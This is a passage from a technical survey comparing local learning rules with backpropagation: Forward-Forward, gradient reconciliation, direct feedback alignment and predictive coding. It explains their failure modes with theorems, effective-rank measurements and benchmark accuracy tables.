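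This is an upper bound, so progress is not guaranteed when the mismatch is large, but it is still possible. The mismatch also includes differences in gradient length, even when the directions agree. In the hand-computed network, the gradient of the first weight was 0.0128 from the final loss and 0.288 from the local loss. Updates using either gradient lowered the final loss, but the mismatch was 0.275, much larger than the final-loss gradient.

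Yang and colleagues found more direct evidence of conflict in a four-layer network. They measured how updating the earlier layers changed each later layer's loss. In the third and fourth layers, these updates raised the loss most of the time.

Successive gradient reconciliation compares two gradients at each boundary between blocks. One is the derivative of the earlier block's loss with respect to its output, and the other is the derivative of the later block's loss with respect to the same activations. The method adds the squared distance between them to the later block's loss. If this distance were zero at every boundary, the local gradients would equal the end-to-end ones.

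However, the method adjusts the later block to suit updates already determined for the earlier one, whereas backpropagation adjusts an early block to suit the later ones. In a 32-layer residual network divided into 16 blocks, the method raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.49% to 85.65%, closing about a seventh of the gap to backpropagation's 92.82%. With only two blocks, it reached 92.91%. On ImageNet, a small vision transformer divided into three blocks reached 78.65%, compared with 79.40% for backpropagation.

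### An error floor in Forward-Forward training

In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) offer two explanations for the poor accuracy of Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm. They consider residual networks in which each of $L$ layers adds only $1/L$ of its output. Each layer gives an example a score, which they call goodness. Some examples are false, such as an image with a wrong label.

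Their first explanation is that all the layers move at once. An update to one layer changes the inputs of the next, which then has to solve a slightly different problem. Let $V_k$ be the average amount by which the layers' losses exceed their minimums after $k$ steps. Wu and colleagues proved a bound of the form

$$V_k \;\le\; \Big(1 - \frac{\eta\mu}{2}\Big)^{k} V_0 \;+\; O\!\left(\frac{e^{2\rho}\beta}{\mu^2}\right).$$

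The first term shrinks to zero, but the second remains as an error floor. The constant $\beta$ is an upper bound on the curvature of the losses, $\mu$ measures their steepness, and $\rho$ is an upper bound on how much the layers amplify a change from earlier layers. The theorem assumes bounded activations, a smooth goodness function, limited sensitivity to changes in earlier layers, and starting weights that give different examples sufficiently different gradients. It also applies only while the weights stay near their starting values, and Wu and colleagues do not show that they do so in long training.

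The floor is part of an upper bound and may be an artifact of the proof. In a toy problem with networks of 2 to 16 layers, the loss fell quickly for about 1,000 steps, then fell more slowly from a level that depended on depth. The learning rate also fell throughout, which may account for some of the slowing.

Under exact gradient descent, a layer's input should change only temporarily as the layers below it train. The first layer's input is the data, which never changes. Once that layer has converged, the second layer's input stops changing too, and so on up the network. Random batches could keep the lower layers changing, so the problem might never go away completely.

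Experiments with other local losses suggest that changing inputs are not the main problem. Wang and colleagues trained InfoPro's blocks one after another, so that each block's inputs came from a block that had finished training. With two blocks, the error of the 110-layer network rose from 6.42% to 7.34%. Yang and colleagues split an 18-layer residual network into four blocks, and it reached 63.65% accuracy on ImageNet when the blocks trained in sequence and 69.44% when they trained together.

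### Error signals that point in one direction

Wu and colleagues' other explanation concerns the directions of the error signals. If goodness is the squared length of a layer's activation vector $h$, its derivative with respect to $h$ is $2h$, so each example's error signal is a positive or negative multiple of its own activation vector. When a layer gives nearly the same activations for all examples, all the error signals lie along nearly the same line.

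Backpropagation can still distinguish two images that have similar activations but different labels, because their errors at the output differ. The Jacobians of the later layers pass both errors back, and the difference between the errors can push the activations apart.

To measure the number of directions, Wu and colleagues use the effective rank $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the amount of squared signal in direction $i$. Four equally strong directions give a rank of 4. If one direction holds 97% of the squared signal and three others hold 1% each, the rank is 1.06.

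The theorem on collapse assumes independent random weights with the same distribution in every layer. If examples are already nearly alike and small differences between them shrink on average, those differences decay exponentially with depth. This resembles the ordered phase of random networks. The theorem does not show that Forward-Forward training produces weights of this kind.

The bound for backpropagation assumes that the Jacobian from a layer to the output is nearly the same for every input and that its singular values lie between $e^{-\bar\rho}$ and $e^{\bar\rho}$. The effective rank at any layer is then at least $e^{-8\bar\rho}$ times the rank at the output. This factor falls from 45% at $\bar\rho = 0.1$ to 0.03% at $\bar\rho = 1$. Measurements on untrained networks with random inputs support the assumption of similar Jacobians, since the largest deviation fell from 1.14 with 4 layers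 to 0.21 with 64.

If we subtract 1 from each layer's effective rank and sum the results, the total grows in proportion to depth for backpropagation but stays bounded for Forward-Forward. This total counts directions and does not predict accuracy.

An experiment that kept the size of every update fixed supports the view that direction matters. In a three-layer convolutional network, Wu and colleagues spread each weight update more evenly over its singular directions. Forward-Forward's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 47.40% to 57.74%, while backpropagation's rose only from 77.56% to 78.97%, which left a gap of 21 points between the two methods.

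### Longer gradient paths under the same kind of loss

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of the cuts by dividing a 12-layer convolutional network into blocks of different lengths. They trained every version with a Forward-Forward loss, but let gradients pass within each block. To classify an image, the network tried all ten labels and chose the one with the highest total goodness. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy and the average effective rank of the error signals over three runs.

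| Blocks × layers per block | Accuracy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 1 | 53.0% | 2.2 |
| 6 × 2 | 58.1% | 5.1 |
| 4 × 3 | 67.6% | 4.9 |
| 3 × 4 | 72.2% | 5.1 |
| 2 × 6 | 76.2% | 7.6 |
| 1 × 12 | 78.7% | 8.0 |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 85.7% | 31.7 |

The version with the shortest gradient paths had the lowest accuracy. Letting the Forward-Forward signal cross all 12 layers raised accuracy by 25.7 points, nearly four fifths of the gap to ordinary backpropagation. The other 6.9 points came with a switch from the goodness objective to cross-entropy, so they reflect the objective more than the path length. This split is approximate because the single-block results varied by about 4 points between runs.

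The 25.7-point gain is not purely an effect of path length, because going from 12 blocks to one also reduces the number of heads and optimizers from 12 to one. Effective rank does not explain the whole gain either, since it stayed near 5 while accuracy rose from 58% to 72%.

Wu and colleagues also compared many local methods on smaller convolutional networks. Three of these methods, listed below backpropagation in the table, show how much the objective and the head matter:

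| Method | 3 layers | 6 layers | 9 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 79.3% | 85.3% | 86.1% |
| Original Forward-Forward | 48.0% | 52.3% | 54.1% |
| Cross-entropy at every layer | 82.5% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| AugLocal | 80.7% | 84.8% | 86.7% |

Replacing goodness with local cross-entropy brought a large gain, and in the three-layer network local cross-entropy beat backpropagation. But adding six more layers barely helped. AugLocal, a method by Ma and colleagues, kept improving with depth and matched backpropagation at nine layers. It gives early layers deep heads, such as a five-layer head for the first layer of the six-layer network. The local method that made the best use of depth therefore had gradient paths about as long as backpropagation's.

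The Forward-Forward results depend heavily on details of the setup. In another test in the same paper, the original algorithm reached 73.7% with a three-layer network of the same widths, instead of 48.0%.

On residual networks of 18 to 108 layers, the best local method with label-based heads matched backpropagation on MNIST but was 5 to 6 points behind on CIFAR-10 and 8 to 14 points behind on CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet. More depth did not widen these gaps. On CIFAR-100, the gap shrank from 13.1 points at 18 layers to 11.1 at 108, and from 11.3 to 7.8 with stronger data augmentation. This conflicts with Wu and colleagues' general conclusion that the gap grows with depth. Each result comes from one run, and the local methods used a different optimizer from backpropagation.

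### Does the gap grow with the size of a language model?

Wu and colleagues also trained transformers of five sizes to predict text. The table gives their perplexity, and its last column converts the gap between local cross-entropy and backpropagation to nats.

| Layers | Parameters | Backpropagation | Local cross-entropy | Forward-Forward | Local gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 million | 138 | 166 | 516 | 0.18 |
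| 4 | 16 million | 68 | 84 | 313 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 30 million | 48 | 64 | 275 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 51 million | 39 | 54 | 256 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 124 million | 28 | 42 | 258 | 0.41 |

The gap more than doubled with size in Wu and colleagues' models, but narrowed slightly in Moon and colleagues' four-block models. Wu and colleagues cut the network after every layer, so their larger models had more cuts, but each block still had one layer. Moon and colleagues kept four blocks and lengthened each from three layers to six. Both results would follow if more cuts hurt and longer blocks help.

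The two studies also differ in their heads and training data. Each block's head in Wu and colleagues' local models was only an output layer over the vocabulary, while Moon and colleagues put at least a small feed-forward network before that layer. Wu and colleagues also trained on only 50 million tokens of text, which the smallest model saw about three times and the largest about 50 times. Their results therefore do not show that the gap must widen with model size when the number of blocks stays fixed.

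### A direct route through random weights

Direct feedback alignment, which Arild Nøkland proposed in 2016, sends the output error to every layer in one step. It replaces the error signal from backpropagation with

$$\tilde g_\ell = B_\ell\, e,$$

where $e$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the last layer's weighted sums and $B_\ell$ is a fixed random matrix. The signal does not shrink with depth, because it crosses no other layers and the scale of $B_\ell$ is a free choice. Unlike a local loss, it also comes from the network's actual output.

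Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to each layer through random matrices, whereas the older feedback alignment method uses random matrices to pass the error back one layer at a time. The direct signal can be large in the early layers, but its direction is initially almost unrelated to the true gradient. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.03. The network can still learn because its forward weights gradually adapt to the random feedback, which brings the signal's direction closer to that of the true gradient.

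Convolutional networks have been a difficult case for direct feedback alignment, despite the title of the 2020 paper *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures*. Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (*Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, 2026) cite a 2019 result in which such networks did no better than guessing on CIFAR-100. They investigated why, using networks with one to four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10.

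In the four-layer networks, the random feedback became more similar to the true gradient at first, but soon stopped improving. Boeshertz and colleagues collected the gradients from 100 training steps and calculated their effective rank, using a different formula from Wu and colleagues. The rank was close to its maximum of 100 with backpropagation, but with feedback alignment it stayed below 20 and ended at 12, so the weights kept moving in much the same few directions.

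Muon, an optimizer that gives all singular directions of an update equal strength, raised the accuracy of the four-layer feedback-alignment network from 58.3% to 69.8%. When Boeshertz and colleagues kept only the few strongest directions but held the update size constant, most of the benefit disappeared in the deeper networks. Adding random noise also increased the number of directions but did not help. Extra directions therefore helped only if they carried some of the learning signal. This fits the finding that shattered gradients harm training even though they point in many directions.

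Batch normalization also helped. The table shows the results of direct feedback alignment in larger networks, including results on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten categories.

| Network and data | Direct feedback alone | With batch normalization and Muon | Backpropagation with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, STL-10 | 47.3% | 74.3% | 86.1% |
| ResNet-18, STL-10 | 11.0% | 70.9% | 84.1% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 21.4% | 50.3% | 69.3% |
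| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.2% | 41.3% | 75.3% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.2% | 26.2% | 56.6% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | diverged | 17.6% | 68.2% |

Direct feedback alone performed close to chance in three of these six cases, even though it gives the output error the shortest possible route to each layer. The improvements are large, but Boeshertz and colleagues did not separate the effect of the extra directions from other benefits of batch normalization, such as more stable activations.

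### A local rule whose signal vanishes

Predictive coding, a local learning rule, can have a vanishing signal of its own. Each layer has a state $z_\ell$ and an error $\epsilon_\ell$, the difference between that state and the value predicted from the layer below. During training, the algorithm fixes the input and the desired output, then adjusts each state in between to reduce the errors, using information only from neighboring layers. After several of these steps, it updates the weights using the local errors.

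If the states start from an ordinary forward pass, every error is zero except the one at the output. The first adjustment moves the state below the output by a small step size $\gamma$ times the error signal. This creates an error $\gamma$ times as large, which moves the next state down by $\gamma$ times that amount. When the signal first arrives at layer $\ell$, it is

$$\epsilon_\ell \approx \gamma^{\,L-\ell}\, J_{\ell+1}^\top \cdots J_L^\top\, \epsilon_L.$$

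This shrinking is in addition to any effect of the Jacobians. With a step size of 0.1, ten layers leave $10^{-10}$ of the signal, even if every Jacobian preserves the signal's length. *ePC* (2025) identified this exponential decay and observed that the signal stalled longer at layers farther from the output. *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen-Pollack Feedback Alignment* (2026) proves an upper bound on the squared error at first arrival that is proportional to $\gamma^{2(L-\ell)}$.

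More steps let the signal build up. Once the states have settled, the errors match backpropagation's error signals, as *Error Highways* (2026) explains. Wu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 shows the effect of stopping early:

| State adjustments per weight update | 3 layers | 6 layers | 9 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.2% | 59.7% | 52.4% |
| 5 | 78.8% | 81.7% | 64.3% |
| 20 | 79.0% | 83.7% | 83.0% |

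With one adjustment, adding layers made the network worse. Five adjustments were enough for a six-layer network but not for a nine-layer one. With 20, the nine-layer network came within about three points of backpropagation's 86.1%.

In *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025) note that earlier predictive coding networks became much less accurate beyond five to seven layers. Their method, which rebalances the errors between layers and changes the weight update, came close to the accuracy of backpropagation in deeper networks.

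*Error-Based Bidirectional Predictive Coding Enables Deep, 4-Bit Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) attributes the decay to simulating the process in small discrete steps on a digital computer, not to predictive coding itself. Orthogonal starting weights and many more steps make much deeper networks trainable. The method in *ePC* removes the decay by adjusting the errors directly instead of the states, but it does this by backpropagating through the whole network, which restores the long gradient path.
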